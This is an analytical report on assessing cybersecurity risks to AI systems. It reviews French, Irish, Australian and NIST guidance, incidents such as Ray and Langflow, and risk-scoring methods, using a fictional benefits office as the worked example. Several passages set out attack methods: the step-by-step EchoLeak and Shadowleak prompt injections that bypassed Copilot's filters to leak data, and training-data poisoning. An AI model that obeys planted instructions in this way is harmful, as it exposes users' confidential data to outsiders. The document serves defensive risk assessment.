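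Only the last scenario requires a trained model from start to finish. ANSSI told the press that classic attacks, such as taking over an administrator's account, remained the most credible against AI systems. As a contrasting example, it described an attacker tampering with the AI that monitors camera footage in a secure warehouse, so that the system learns to treat anyone in clothes of a certain colour as harmless and raises no alarm. ANSSI considers this attack particularly complex and says it would take a great deal of preparation.

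Corrupting a model's training can be much easier when the product learns from strangers. NCSC-IE recount that in 2016 Twitter users flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with racist and misogynistic messages, which they could do without breaking into anything. Tay learned from its conversations and was posting similar messages within 24 hours, so Microsoft took it offline.

The signatories consider the third scenario especially serious when an AI system is connected to industrial equipment, because an attack could then have physical effects. They also warn, under human and organisational failure, that years of heavy automation may leave an organisation with nobody who can do the work when the system fails.

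These descriptions are short, and most leave out part of a full scenario. The attacker is usually an unnamed "malicious actor", and the fourth scenario does not require an attacker at all. An organisation that copies the five headings into its own assessment still has to work out who would attack it and why.

Official summaries have also altered the list. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence* gives the fourth item as "long-term loss of control over information systems", with no mention of unapproved tools. It calls all five risks "AI-specific", which is wrong for at least the first. It also recommends prohibiting the use of AI to automate critical actions, whereas the original recommends limiting it.

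### Ireland's public-sector assessment

The Irish assessment is narrower and more detailed. NCSC-IE wrote it mainly for the senior managers who run technology and security in public bodies. They began with existing standards, agency guidance and industry reports on threats, then presented their plan to GovCORE, a group they consult on public-sector security. Next, they carried out a small survey and interviews with selected organisations and analysed the results. They also drew on attacks around the world for their scenarios and case studies.

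NCSC-IE sets out what belongs to each of the six asset groups listed earlier, why the group matters and which threats it faces. The entry on identity and access management covers API keys, service accounts and the access that suppliers keep for support work. The agency explains that AI systems often need wide access to data, and that their passwords and keys multiply until they become hard to manage. An assessor at the benefits office who followed this entry would soon find the service account that can read every case file.

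The threat column lists prompt injection under identity and access management and under AI agents, but not under data, even though NCSC-IE elsewhere names data theft as a result of such attacks. Someone responsible only for data could read that row, prepare for poisoning and model inversion, and overlook prompt injection through a hostile email.

NCSC-IE then give one fictional scenario for each phase of the life cycle.

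| Phase | Attacker | Path | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | None identified | Consultants choose a model for its cost and performance, and it favours a foreign state's interests | A government department bases its diplomacy on slanted analysis |
| Development | State-sponsored group | The group enters the development environment and adds data-stealing scripts to a diagnostic tool | Patients' data leaks and they receive wrong diagnoses |
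| Deployment | Cybercriminal | The criminal exploits a flaw in the platform that coordinates AI agents for tax filings | The state pays fraudulent refunds and loses taxpayers' data |
| Maintenance | Disgruntled employee | The employee alters records of past electricity use | Bad forecasts cause power shortages |
| End of life | Espionage group | The group compromises a supplier's AI product that a water utility is about to retire | False readings hide contaminated water |

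Four of the five scenarios have an attacker with some kind of motive, so they are closer to full scenarios than those in the joint analysis. Going through the phases in order also brings up the water system that is being retired, which none of the joint scenarios would suggest. The espionage group strikes during the changeover between the old and new systems, when staff may be paying less attention to the old one.

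However, every step of the attack succeeds in each of these scenarios, and NCSC-IE do not estimate how likely that is. The hospital attack is also roundabout, because intruders who already have access to the development environment may be able to copy patient data directly from it, without touching the diagnostic tool. An organisation that uses these scenarios should check whether a simpler attack would do the same damage.

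### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a worker's emails and files to answer questions. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which in outline went like this:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business. It contains instructions for Copilot, phrased as if for a human reader, and Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets it through.
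2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the outsider's email along with confidential documents.
3. Copilot follows the planted instructions. It adds an image to its answer and writes confidential details into the image's web address.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically. The request passes through a Microsoft service that the software trusts and carries the details to the outsider's server.

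The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft had defences at several of these steps, including one that removed outside links from answers and one that blocked images from unknown websites, but the researchers found a way around each.

This closely matches the third joint scenario, spread through interconnections. ANSSI and its partners published their analysis the month after the discovery and four months before the discovery became public. They described indirect prompt injection as a way to extract sensitive information through connected systems.

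Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and published the vulnerability on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. (CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities.) CISA had seen no exploitation, according to its assessment in the GCVE (2025) database. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. NCSC-IE's short account does not mention the lack of known attacks, so a reader could easily mistake EchoLeak for a real theft. EchoLeak was a working demonstration against a widely used product. It is good evidence that the attack path existed, but not that criminals were using it.

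Microsoft gave the vulnerability a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. Much of the gap arises because Microsoft decided that the harm reached beyond the vulnerable component and NVD decided that it did not. Copilot's access to mail and files was a normal part of the product, so it is not obvious where the AI system ended and other systems began. An organisation that maps its own interconnections will face the same difficulty.

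Reddy and Gujral's recommendations include keeping outside emails strictly apart from internal documents in the prompt. They write that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. Customers who use these options lose some useful answers, since many legitimate emails come from outside.

EchoLeak also points to a possible gap at the benefits office. The office's assistant cannot send email, but Copilot could not send email on its own either. If the caseworker's screen loads images from web addresses in a draft, a planted instruction might get data from a case file out in the same way. The office should ask its contractor to switch off automatic image loading.

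Blocking this on the office's own computers would not work for every product. In another demonstration, Shadowleak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from the inbox to an attacker's web address. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's organisation might have no log of it.

### Ray and Langflow

The attacks on Ray, a framework for running AI workloads across many machines, belong to the first joint scenario. Some organisations left Ray's interface for submitting jobs open to the internet, and Ray did not check who was using it. An attacker could submit a program as a job, and the cluster would run it.

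In the earlier attacks, the attackers stole proprietary data, among other things. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a new campaign that turned Ray clusters into a self-spreading network of hijacked machines. The attackers used the machines' expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency, which would have worked just as well on clusters that had never run an AI model.

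NCSC-IE date the first attacks to 2024 and call the flaws "zero-day vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that attackers exploit before a fix or public warning exists. The primary record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), is dated 28 November 2023. De Yeager, in *ShadowRay 2.0*, puts the first wave of attacks between September 2023 and March 2024. Some early victims may therefore have had no public warning, but anyone attacked in 2024 could have known about the flaw.

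People also disagree about whether it is a flaw. Ray's maker says the report is irrelevant because the documentation tells users to run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. By that argument, the organisations that opened it to the internet caused the problem themselves. Yet researchers quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when they first investigated. Exposure does not mean that attackers got in, but a warning that so many users miss or ignore is weak protection.

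According to De Yeager, the flaw was still unpatched during the 2025 campaign because leaving out the check was a design decision. An audit that only looked for missing updates could therefore have passed a vulnerable cluster, so assessors also need to test whether an outsider can reach the interface.

NCSC-IE places Ray under the end-of-life phase as an example of problems with older systems. Ray was in wide use at the time, so it seems to fit better under exposed interfaces and insecure networking, which NCSC-IE lists under deployment.

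The same case study contains a more serious mistake about Langflow, a tool for building AI agents and workflows. NCSC-IE describe a Langflow vulnerability from January 2025 but link to CVE-2026-33017. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates from 20 March 2026, and CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit five days later. MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the record for an earlier Langflow flaw, was published on 7 April 2025, so it does not match January either.

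Both flaws let a stranger run code on a Langflow server without signing in, so they are easy to confuse. But they are in different parts of the program. Version 1.3.0 fixed the first, and version 1.9.0 fixed the second. An organisation that updated to 1.3.0 in 2025 and then assumed the Irish case study described the first flaw would still be vulnerable to the second.

### Malicious packages and supply-chain guidance

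Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They install packages of ready-made code from public collections such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. In 2025, NCSC-IE report, attackers attributed to the Lazarus Group, which they describe as state-aligned, used this habit in the following way:

1. The attackers published harmful packages on npm and PyPI.
2. They posed as recruiters and gave software developers a coding task as part of a supposed job application.
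3. The task required one of the packages. A developer who installed it also installed the attackers' code.
4. From the developer's computer, the attackers could try to steal data, plant backdoors or reach the systems that build and release the employer's software.

This is the second joint scenario, and only its choice of target relates to AI. It is not poisoning in the agencies' sense, although people often call such packages "poisoned".

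In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly received a program that mined cryptocurrency. Advice to avoid unfamiliar packages would not have helped them, because they had asked for a real library and got a tampered version of it.

The 2024 case appears in Australian-led international guidance on AI supply chains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) released the first version on 16 October 2025, then revised it in March 2026 with seven partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA). Readers may know the guidance as the NSA's, because the agency lists it among its own publications with the date 13 March 2026. Four of the seven partners, from Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, had also signed the French-led analysis. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026)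 adds, among other things, sections on testing models' performance and on quarantining outside data before use.

The full text, also available as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, covers the three pillars of the joint analysis and adds outside services, such as a company that hosts data or runs an entire AI system for a client. For each risk, it gives a question to ask a supplier or one's own staff, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?"

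Some model file formats can hold program code as well as parameters, and this code runs when a user loads the model. An attacker can add harmful code to such a file and upload it to a website where developers share models. The guidance from NCSC-NZ and the other agencies cites 2025 research which found that such files were still getting past the sites' security checks. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among a model's parameters, which antivirus programs may not scan. The agencies recommend formats that store only the parameters, and they see few disadvantages in using them.

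This also suggests how the Irish hospital scenario could work. The "scripts" that the attackers add to the diagnostic model could be stored in the model's file or in the software around it. Retraining the model would not necessarily remove them.

Another common recommendation is to use checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. A checksum can reveal tampering between the publisher and the user, but if an attacker altered the file before publication, the checksum will still match. The agencies make this point about training data, and it applies equally to software and models.

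They give little evidence of actual attacks. They write that hostile actors are already poisoning training data and that "several organisations" have been victims, but they name none and describe no harm. This makes their claim hard to weigh against ANSSI's view that ordinary attacks are more credible. The documented incidents above mostly support ANSSI. Attackers took over Ray through an open interface and spread malware through ordinary software packages.

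Much of this guidance covers work that others do for the benefits office. The office never downloads a model file, so the model company has to deal with that risk, and the contractor chooses the software packages. But the office can use its contracts to ask for a list of those packages, restrict the use of claimants' data for training and require prompt reports of any incident.

### Harm without an attacker

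Both assessments also cover events that are not attacks, such as shadow AI (the use of unapproved AI tools). ANSSI and its partners limit the term to mainstream generative AI, while NCSC-IE includes any AI tool.

Suppose a caseworker pastes a long medical letter into a free chatbot on a personal phone and asks for a summary. The letter has gone to a company that has no agreement with the office, and the office has no record that it was sent. This harms confidentiality just as a small data theft would. NCSC-IE therefore treats unauthorised AI use as a form of insider threat, even when there is no malice.

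Banning shadow AI may not stop it, since staff without access to an approved tool have the same work to do as colleagues with access. NCSC-IE found that half of the organisations it surveyed offered cloud-based language models to only some of their staff, and it suggests that this adds to shadow AI in some cases.

Zillow's losses on overvalued houses, described earlier, involved no attack or leak. They would not fit the joint analysis's scenario for malfunctioning responses, which begins with an attacker corrupting the training data. If sellers had given false details about their houses to get higher offers, that would have been an evasion attack and a security event.

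Security teams still have reason to study the Zillow case, because regularly checking a model's predictions against actual outcomes can reveal both a changing market and poisoning. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend performance testing for both purposes. A public body could therefore adopt the test that might have caught Zillow's problem without listing the case as an attack.

The slanted diplomatic model in the first Irish scenario is the hardest to classify. NCSC-IE cite a 2025 study in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 produced more propaganda and anti-Western bias than its competitors. They write about "Chinese models" in general, although the study's title names only DeepSeek-R1 and one American model. More importantly, a difference in answers does not show whether someone shaped the model on purpose to influence foreign governments or whether it absorbed the views in its training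 text.

Influence would be an attack only if it were deliberate, which a buyer usually cannot prove. The supply-chain guidance labels its entry on biased data "not an intentional attack", but the entry also warns that whoever controls a supplier can affect a model's bias, and that control may change hands. The department in the scenario can act without knowing whether a bias is deliberate. It can put the same diplomatic questions to several models from different countries, compare the answers, and reject a model that consistently favours one government.

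## Risk-based assessment and how risk is estimated

An attack scenario tells an organisation what could happen. To decide what to do about it, the organisation also needs to know how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do. Risk combines the two, and the simplest formula multiplies them:

risk = likelihood × impact

If a data theft has a 2% chance of happening in any year and would cost €500,000, the risk is €10,000 a year. Assessors often lack such figures and use levels such as "low" and "high" instead.

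In a risk-based approach, each organisation chooses its security measures using risk estimates for its own systems. The alternative is to require the same measures of everyone, which is easy to check but treats a tool that suggests wording for newsletters the same as one that reads benefit claimants' medical letters. Strict rules would waste the newsletter team's money, and light ones would leave the claimants with too little protection.

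The main weakness of a risk-based approach is that it depends on good judgement. ANSSI and its partners recommend this approach in their joint analysis, but they also write that users still tend to underestimate AI-related cyber risks. The people who estimate a risk may have to pay for the measures, which gives them a reason to score it low. Some methods guard against both problems by requiring basic measures of everyone and using risk estimates to decide on the rest.

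### Sensitivity and autonomy

ANSSI and its partners advise organisations to assess how sensitive a use case is before choosing an AI system for it. The system's complexity, security maturity, auditability and explainability should match the security and privacy needs of that use.

The agencies give no scale for sensitivity, so the fictional benefits office has to work out its own. It could compare the harm from two failures. If everything the assistant reads became public, the harm would be very serious, because the case files contain medical details and the addresses of people hiding from violent relatives. If every draft were wrong, caseworkers would have to write their own replies for a while, which would be a nuisance. The office therefore needs strong protection for confidentiality, but it can tolerate a model that sometimes makes unexplained mistakes, provided a person checks each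 draft.

The joint analysis also recommends adjusting a system's autonomy according to the risk analysis, business needs and how critical its actions are, with human approval where necessary. For example, an assistant that automatically acknowledged each email could do little harm. If it sent full replies, it could disclose an address before anyone noticed, and if it approved claims, it could pay a fraudster.

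Human approval helps only when people catch the mistakes. If a planted instruction distorts ten drafts and caseworkers notice seven, the other three still go out. The office could measure this by putting a few deliberately wrong drafts in the queue and counting how many staff stop.

### EBIOS Risk Manager

ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019) describes France's general method for assessing digital risk. The method has five workshops, and the scenario of the man who wants his former partner's new address shows what each one adds.

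1. Scope and security baseline. Participants list the organisation's missions, the information and processes that matter to them, and the equipment that supports these. They also check which standard security rules the organisation already follows. Claimants' addresses are an important asset here, and the case database and the assistant support it.
2. Risk origins. Participants pair possible attackers with their aims. The former partner wants one address, while a criminal gang might want every file. An office that thought only of gangs and foreign states would miss him.
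3. Strategic scenarios. Participants map the routes an attacker might take through the organisation and its suppliers, and rate how severe the result would be. The man's route runs through the shared mailbox.
4. Operational scenarios. Technical staff break each route into individual actions and rate its likelihood. The man needs a case number, a convincing email, a planted instruction that works and a caseworker who does not notice.
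5. Risk treatment. Managers compare the risks, choose measures and decide which remaining risks to accept.

The order lets a manager judge how serious a leaked address would be without knowing anything about prompt injection, and lets a technician estimate the chance of an attack without deciding what duties the office has to its claimants.

In the third workshop, participants can also score the danger that each outside organisation presents:

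threat level = (dependence × penetration) ÷ (security maturity × trust)

Penetration means how far the outsider's access reaches into the organisation's systems. Suppose the office scores each factor from 1 to 4. The contractor that maintains the assistant gets 3 for dependence, 4 for penetration, 2 for maturity and 3 for trust, so its threat level is (3 × 4) ÷ (2 × 3) = 2. The model company gets 4, 2, 4 and 3, so its threat level is (4 × 2) ÷ (4 × 3), or about 0.7. On these figures, the office should look at the contractor's access first, though it may have worried mostly about the model company.

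ANSSI describes the method as a synthesis of "conformity" and "scenarios". Participants use standard rules for common problems and save the slower work of building scenarios for deliberate, targeted attacks, which combines a fixed minimum with a risk estimate as described above. The method covers digital systems in general, so participants need to know about poisoning, extraction and prompt injection already. If nobody in the fourth workshop knows about these attacks, the assessment will cover AI risks only superficially.

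### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The framework that NIST published in January 2023 covers harm of every kind from AI systems, including harm that involves no attacker. It groups the work into four functions:

- Govern: leaders set policies, assign responsibilities and say how much risk they will accept. This work supports the other three functions.
- Map: staff describe what the system is for, where it operates and whom it could affect. At the benefits office, this would bring in the claimants, who never use the assistant.
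- Measure: staff test and monitor the system, with numbers or expert judgement, against a set of desirable properties that includes security.
- Manage: the organisation ranks the risks, acts on the most important and plans for incidents.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not specify how much risk is tolerable or require a scoring formula, so two organisations could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same product. It leaves most of the detail on security to NIST's other guidance, including the general Cybersecurity Framework. At the end of 2025, NIST was revising the AI framework under the federal government's AI Action Plan.

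### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as knowing which outside services the organisation depends on. A profile adapts this list to a particular subject. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers all 106 outcomes for AI in three focus areas, which are protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI in cyber defence ("Defend"), and building resilience against attackers who use AI ("Thwart").

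For each area, an outcome gets a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). The last does not mean low, since every outcome deserves attention, but an organisation can usually deal with it after the others. Three of the outcomes under the framework's Govern function look like this:

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation knows which services it depends on | 1 | 2 | 3 |
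| It understands its legal and contractual duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| It has stated how much risk it will accept | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These priorities are general advice and contain no estimate of likelihood or impact for any one organisation. Megas and colleagues call the ratings subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. The benefits office would have good reason to do so, because it handles medical letters under data protection law and legal duties have the lowest urgency in the "Secure" column.

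NIST may not keep the ratings. It received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and many readers found the scheme unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session that April, discusses refining the three levels, adding a fourth, or replacing priorities with a scale of how far AI changes each outcome. NIST preferred to drop priorities altogether.

NIST reasoned that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, that any ranking would soon be out of date, and that organisations using two profiles might find conflicting rankings. A security manager might also struggle to get money for a measure that NIST had rated 3. These are fair points, but a small office without its own ranking would face 106 outcomes with no suggested starting point. NIST acknowledges that priorities help organisations with limited resources decide what to do first.

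The draft's future form is still undecided. In August 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) summarised January's discussion of the draft, including concerns about how stable the Profile would be over time. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST planned to publish the next version, an initial public draft, in 2026, but in mid-November NIST still offered only the preliminary draft.

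NIST's project page now calls it the "Cyber SI Profile". The page does not explain the change, but it follows from the executive order on "super intelligence" mentioned earlier. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order gives the term the existing legal meaning of artificial intelligence, so the Profile covers the same systems as before. The name could still mislead, because the technology industry usually reserves "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. A benefits office that uses a drafting assistant might reasonably think that a "Cyber SI Profile" did not apply to it.

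The same change affects the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that refers to "SI systems" and focuses on attacks on agents. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

### Scoring the benefits-office assistant

None of these frameworks supplies a score for a particular system, so the benefits office makes its own scales. It writes down what each level means, because one person may call an event "unlikely" when another would expect it once a year.

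| Level | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Under €10,000 and no serious harm to anyone |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | €10,000 to €100,000, or late payments to many claimants |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | €100,000 to €1 million, or serious distress to many claimants |
| 4 | Above 50% | Over €1 million, or danger to someone's life |

Staff then score three scenarios, multiplying likelihood by impact. They also consider having the program remove home addresses and telephone numbers from the case file before it builds the prompt.

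| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man obtains his former partner's new address by email | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| A criminal steals the service account's password and copies the case files | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Someone floods the mailbox and the assistant stops for two days | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The measure lowers the likelihood of the first scenario from 2 to 1. Some risk remains because a landlord's letter in the file may mention the street, and a caseworker can still look up the address by hand. The impact stays at 4 because the woman would be in just as much danger if the man succeeded. With the measure in place, the assistant can no longer draft a reply that confirms a change of address.

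The other two risks stay the same. The service account can still read every file, so password theft is now the highest risk on the list and the obvious one to spend money on next.

Calculating a residual risk of 4 does not establish whether that risk is acceptable. ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024) lists validating the acceptable level of risk among the method's purposes. At the benefits office, the manager, rather than the contractor, should make that decision, record the reasons and set a date to review it.

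The scores depend on assumptions that the table does not show. The theft is rated 3 for impact on the assumption that the criminal wants money and does not publish the files. If the addresses appeared online, violent relatives could look them up, which would raise the impact to 4 and the score to 8.

### Expected annual loss

Instead of a score, the office can estimate a risk in money:

expected annual loss = expected number of events a year × average loss per event

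For the password theft, the office's staff and an outside adviser agree on ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true values. They put the frequency at between 0.5% and 10% a year. If the theft happens, they expect to spend €50,000 to €400,000 on investigators, lawyers and overtime, and €5 to €100 on each of 12,000 claimants for letters, support and compensation. The total loss is therefore between €110,000 and €1.6 million.

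Multiplying the two lowest figures gives €550 a year, and multiplying the two highest gives €160,000. Both extremes are improbable, because the frequency and the cost would have to be at the same end of their ranges. A better method treats each as a spread of possible values. If the two are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a common choice for quantities that can be many times larger than their typical value), the results are:

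- a middle estimate of about €9,400 a year
- a 90% range from about €1,300 to €70,000
- an average of about €20,000

The average is the expected annual loss. It is more than twice the middle estimate because a small chance of a very costly theft raises it.

This helps with decisions about spending. Suppose that limiting the service account to one case file per email would halve the risk and cost €4,000 a year. The limit would save about €10,000 a year on average, so it looks worthwhile. At the bottom of the range it would save only about €650, which is less than it costs, so the office can't be certain. It might still be worthwhile even then, because a loss of €1.6 million in one year could harm a small public body more than the average suggests.

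Money is a poor measure of the risk posed by the man looking for his former partner. The office could put a price on the danger to her, but few managers would want to defend leaving her unprotected because the expected loss was low. They can sensibly keep a separate rule for threats to life.

### When a risk matrix gives the wrong order

Tables that combine levels of likelihood and impact are called risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known criticism of them, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating, so a typical one can reliably compare only a small share of the pairs of risks an organisation might enter.

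The benefits office's table has this fault. The theft scores 6 and the mailbox flood scores 3, but the flood could have the higher expected loss. A theft near the bottom of its bands, with a 1.2% chance and a cost of €120,000, has an expected loss of €1,440 a year. A flood near the top of its bands, with a 45% chance and a cost of €9,500, has an expected loss of €4,275 a year.

Cox found that risk matrices make the worst errors when frequent events are mild and rare events are severe. In some of these cases, a matrix does worse than choosing at random. Security risks often follow this pattern. For example, junk mail arrives every day, while the theft of a whole database might happen once in a career.

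Matrices are a reasonable way to sort risks and get people to talk when the risks are far apart. Managers who would never agree on a percentage can agree that one scenario is worse than another, and the discussion may bring up facts that nobody had written down. The case for matrices is weak when scores are close or when large sums depend on the order. The office can then estimate the loss directly, as it did for the theft. The theft's average loss of €20,000 is well above the flood's maximum expected loss of €5,000, so the theft probably belongs higher. However, the theft's range goes down to €1,300, and a single score of 6 does not show that uncertainty.

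### Thin data

Expected loss also has a weakness, because someone has to estimate how often each attack will happen. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from data on millions of houses, but organisations may not disclose attacks or even notice them. ANSSI and its partners give no frequencies for their five scenarios. Megas and colleagues expect many AI-enabled attacks to go undetected until defenders understand them better.

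A record with no attacks can be consistent with a substantial risk. Suppose twenty similar offices have each used an assistant for two years and none has had its case files stolen. Those forty office-years are still compatible with a theft frequency of about 7% a year, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no thefts. The office's estimate of 0.5% to 10% was a judgement, and this record would hardly narrow it.

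When data are thin, a range is the honest way to estimate frequency because it at least shows how much the office does not know. It also helps the office decide what is worth finding out. If the decision would be the same anywhere in the range, the office can act without a more precise estimate.

### Attackers who use AI

Even a good historical record can mislead if attackers change. The joint analysis noted in February 2025 that AI lowers the expertise needed for existing kinds of attack and lets attackers work on a larger scale. By the end of that year, Megas and colleagues described AI agents that could run network scanners, password crackers and tools for exploiting software flaws with increasing independence. They add that AI can help attackers find flaws and carry out attacks faster.

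Speed matters because defenders often have to fix a flaw before attackers can exploit it. Suppose that when a supplier publishes a fix for the office's server software, attackers usually need thirty days to turn the published details into a working attack, and the office installs the fix within fourteen. The office has always installed fixes in time, so it has no recorded break-ins. If AI models reduce the attackers' thirty days to three, the office is exposed for up to eleven days after every such fix. Its past frequency of zero break-ins is then a very poor guide to its risk, even though nothing at the office has changed.

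Lower skill requirements affect a different scenario. The man looking for his former partner may not have known how to write an instruction that a language model would follow. He could now ask a chatbot for help, which removes that obstacle while his motive remains as strong as before.

Defenders have the same tools and could use them to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The net effect on likelihood therefore depends on who acts faster. A software company that tests its own code with a model may become safer, while a town office that waits for the monthly maintenance visit becomes less safe, so a national average would be wrong for both. Megas and colleagues recommend reviewing the organisation's tolerance for risk frequently because threats and defences keep changing. The benefits office should review its likelihood scores frequently too, preferably when a new attack method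 appears rather than at the end of the year.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009) to avoid relying on past attack frequencies. The defender models the attacker's decision, including what the attacker wants, what an attack costs and how likely it is to work. Because the defender is unsure about these values, they use ranges, from which they calculate the probability that an attack will take place.

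Suppose a thief who considers attacking the benefits office has a 5% chance of success and would have to spend €2,000 in time and tools. The attack is worthwhile if

0.05 × value of the files > €2,000

which means the files must be worth more than €40,000 to the thief. The office does not know their value to any particular thief and treats every figure from zero to €100,000 as equally likely. On that assumption, 60% of the thieves who consider an attack will try, and 5% of those will succeed, so 3% of all of them get the files.

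The office can now change one assumption at a time.

| Cost of an attack | Chance of success | Share who attack | Share who get the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| €2,000 | 2.5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| €500 | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| €500 | 2.5% | 80% | 2% |

When an attack costs €2,000, a measure that halves the chance of success cuts thefts to a sixth, because many thieves give up. If AI tools bring the cost down to €500, the same measure cuts thefts only to a little under half. The office would miss this difference if it used a fixed frequency, because it would be assuming that attackers keep coming at the same rate whatever the defender does. Cox made a similar criticism of fixed probabilities in another 2008 article, on terrorism.

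The method's weakness is that it needs more guesses than a matrix does. The office has to guess the thief's costs and profits, and expressing the results as percentages could make them look more precise than they are. The method is also less suited to attackers who may not weigh costs against benefits, such as a man obsessed with finding his former partner. A small office would probably get the most practical use from asking a few questions about each attacker: what the attack costs, what has made it cheaper, and what would make the attacker give up.

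### Whether AI risk belongs in existing frameworks

Cybersecurity agencies mostly want organisations to handle AI within the security frameworks they already use. Megas and colleagues write that their Profile is not meant to replace any of these frameworks, and the people NIST consulted felt strongly that it should not create something new. ANSSI differs slightly in promoting existing cyber regulation together with new rules for AI's specific features.

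An AI system is software running on ordinary computers, so ANSSI and its partners infer that it faces the same threats as any other information system. The attacks on Ray and the malicious software packages described earlier support this inference.

Existing security measures work against many threats to AI systems. NIST gives the example of encryption, which protects a stored file in the same way whether it contains model parameters or financial records. Closing a network port would have kept outsiders out of Ray, and doing so required no knowledge of machine learning.

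The agencies must also assume that AI-specific weaknesses can be handled by adding to existing frameworks, and this assumption is disputed. Commenters on the Profile objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses for outcomes where AI seems to change nothing. Some argued that language models bring prompt attacks, parameter theft and training data risks that go beyond standard controls. Others proposed minimum standards for areas such as monitoring data, records of where components come from and the privileges of AI agents.

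The case that AI differs in kind can go further than those comments. Ordinary security work assumes that somebody can find the faulty line of code, the supplier can correct it, and a test can confirm the fix, but a model has no such line. Megas and colleagues themselves describe AI vulnerabilities as harder to predict, verify and diagnose than those of other systems, and say that some are inherent in the model or its training data. If prompt injection can't be fully fixed, as David C of Britain's NCSC argued, an organisation can't rely on a future update to remove the flaw. Supporters of system-theoretic analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, would add that harm can occur even when no part is faulty.

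Defenders of the existing frameworks can answer that the frameworks' outcomes are broad enough to cover this. An organisation can identify a vulnerability, limit its effects and accept the remaining risk, whether or not a repair exists. Security teams have long protected old industrial machines that nobody can update, usually by restricting what can reach them, and giving the assistant access to fewer case files applies the same idea.

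That answer works for outcomes but not always for the methods people use to achieve them. A scan for missing updates gives reasonable evidence that a web server has no known flaws, but no evidence that a model will resist a planted instruction. NIST seems to accept that some methods need work. Its November 2026 announcement on AI incidents refers to "unique challenges" and lists updates to its general incident response guidelines as future work.

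There is also a practical argument for a single framework. The organisation has one budget and often one small security team. If AI had a separate process, each group could assume the other had dealt with the service account. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes how organisations can feed their technology risk registers into one enterprise risk profile. The benefits office manager could then compare the risk from the stolen password with the risk from a leaking roof or a staff shortage.

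On balance, the agencies are right about where AI risks should be recorded and who should own them. Their case is weaker if they mean that existing methods are enough. NIST's proposed rewording of the disputed phrase does not fully resolve this. The new phrase, "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", is more cautious. But under NIST's preferred definition, the existing programme's activities still count as sufficient for AI systems, even though failing to identify a difference does not show that none exists. NIST also considered a safer definition, which reminded organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, their connections and their outputs.

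The benefits office can keep its existing framework and check, for each outcome, whether its usual evidence is valid for a model. For example, after updating ordinary software, the contractor confirms that everything still runs and reads the supplier's list of changes. But when the model company replaces its model, everything may still run even though the new model follows planted instructions that the old one ignored. The contractor should therefore keep a set of invented emails, some with planted instructions, and run them through the assistant after every replacement.

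## Assessing AI agents that act on other systems

The benefits-office assistant described so far only writes drafts. Suppose the office lets it send routine replies, update contact details and change bank details for payments. The model still has the same weaknesses, but a planted instruction could now send a woman's address to her former partner without anyone at the office seeing it. The assistant is now an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions through tools and other systems with little or no human intervention.

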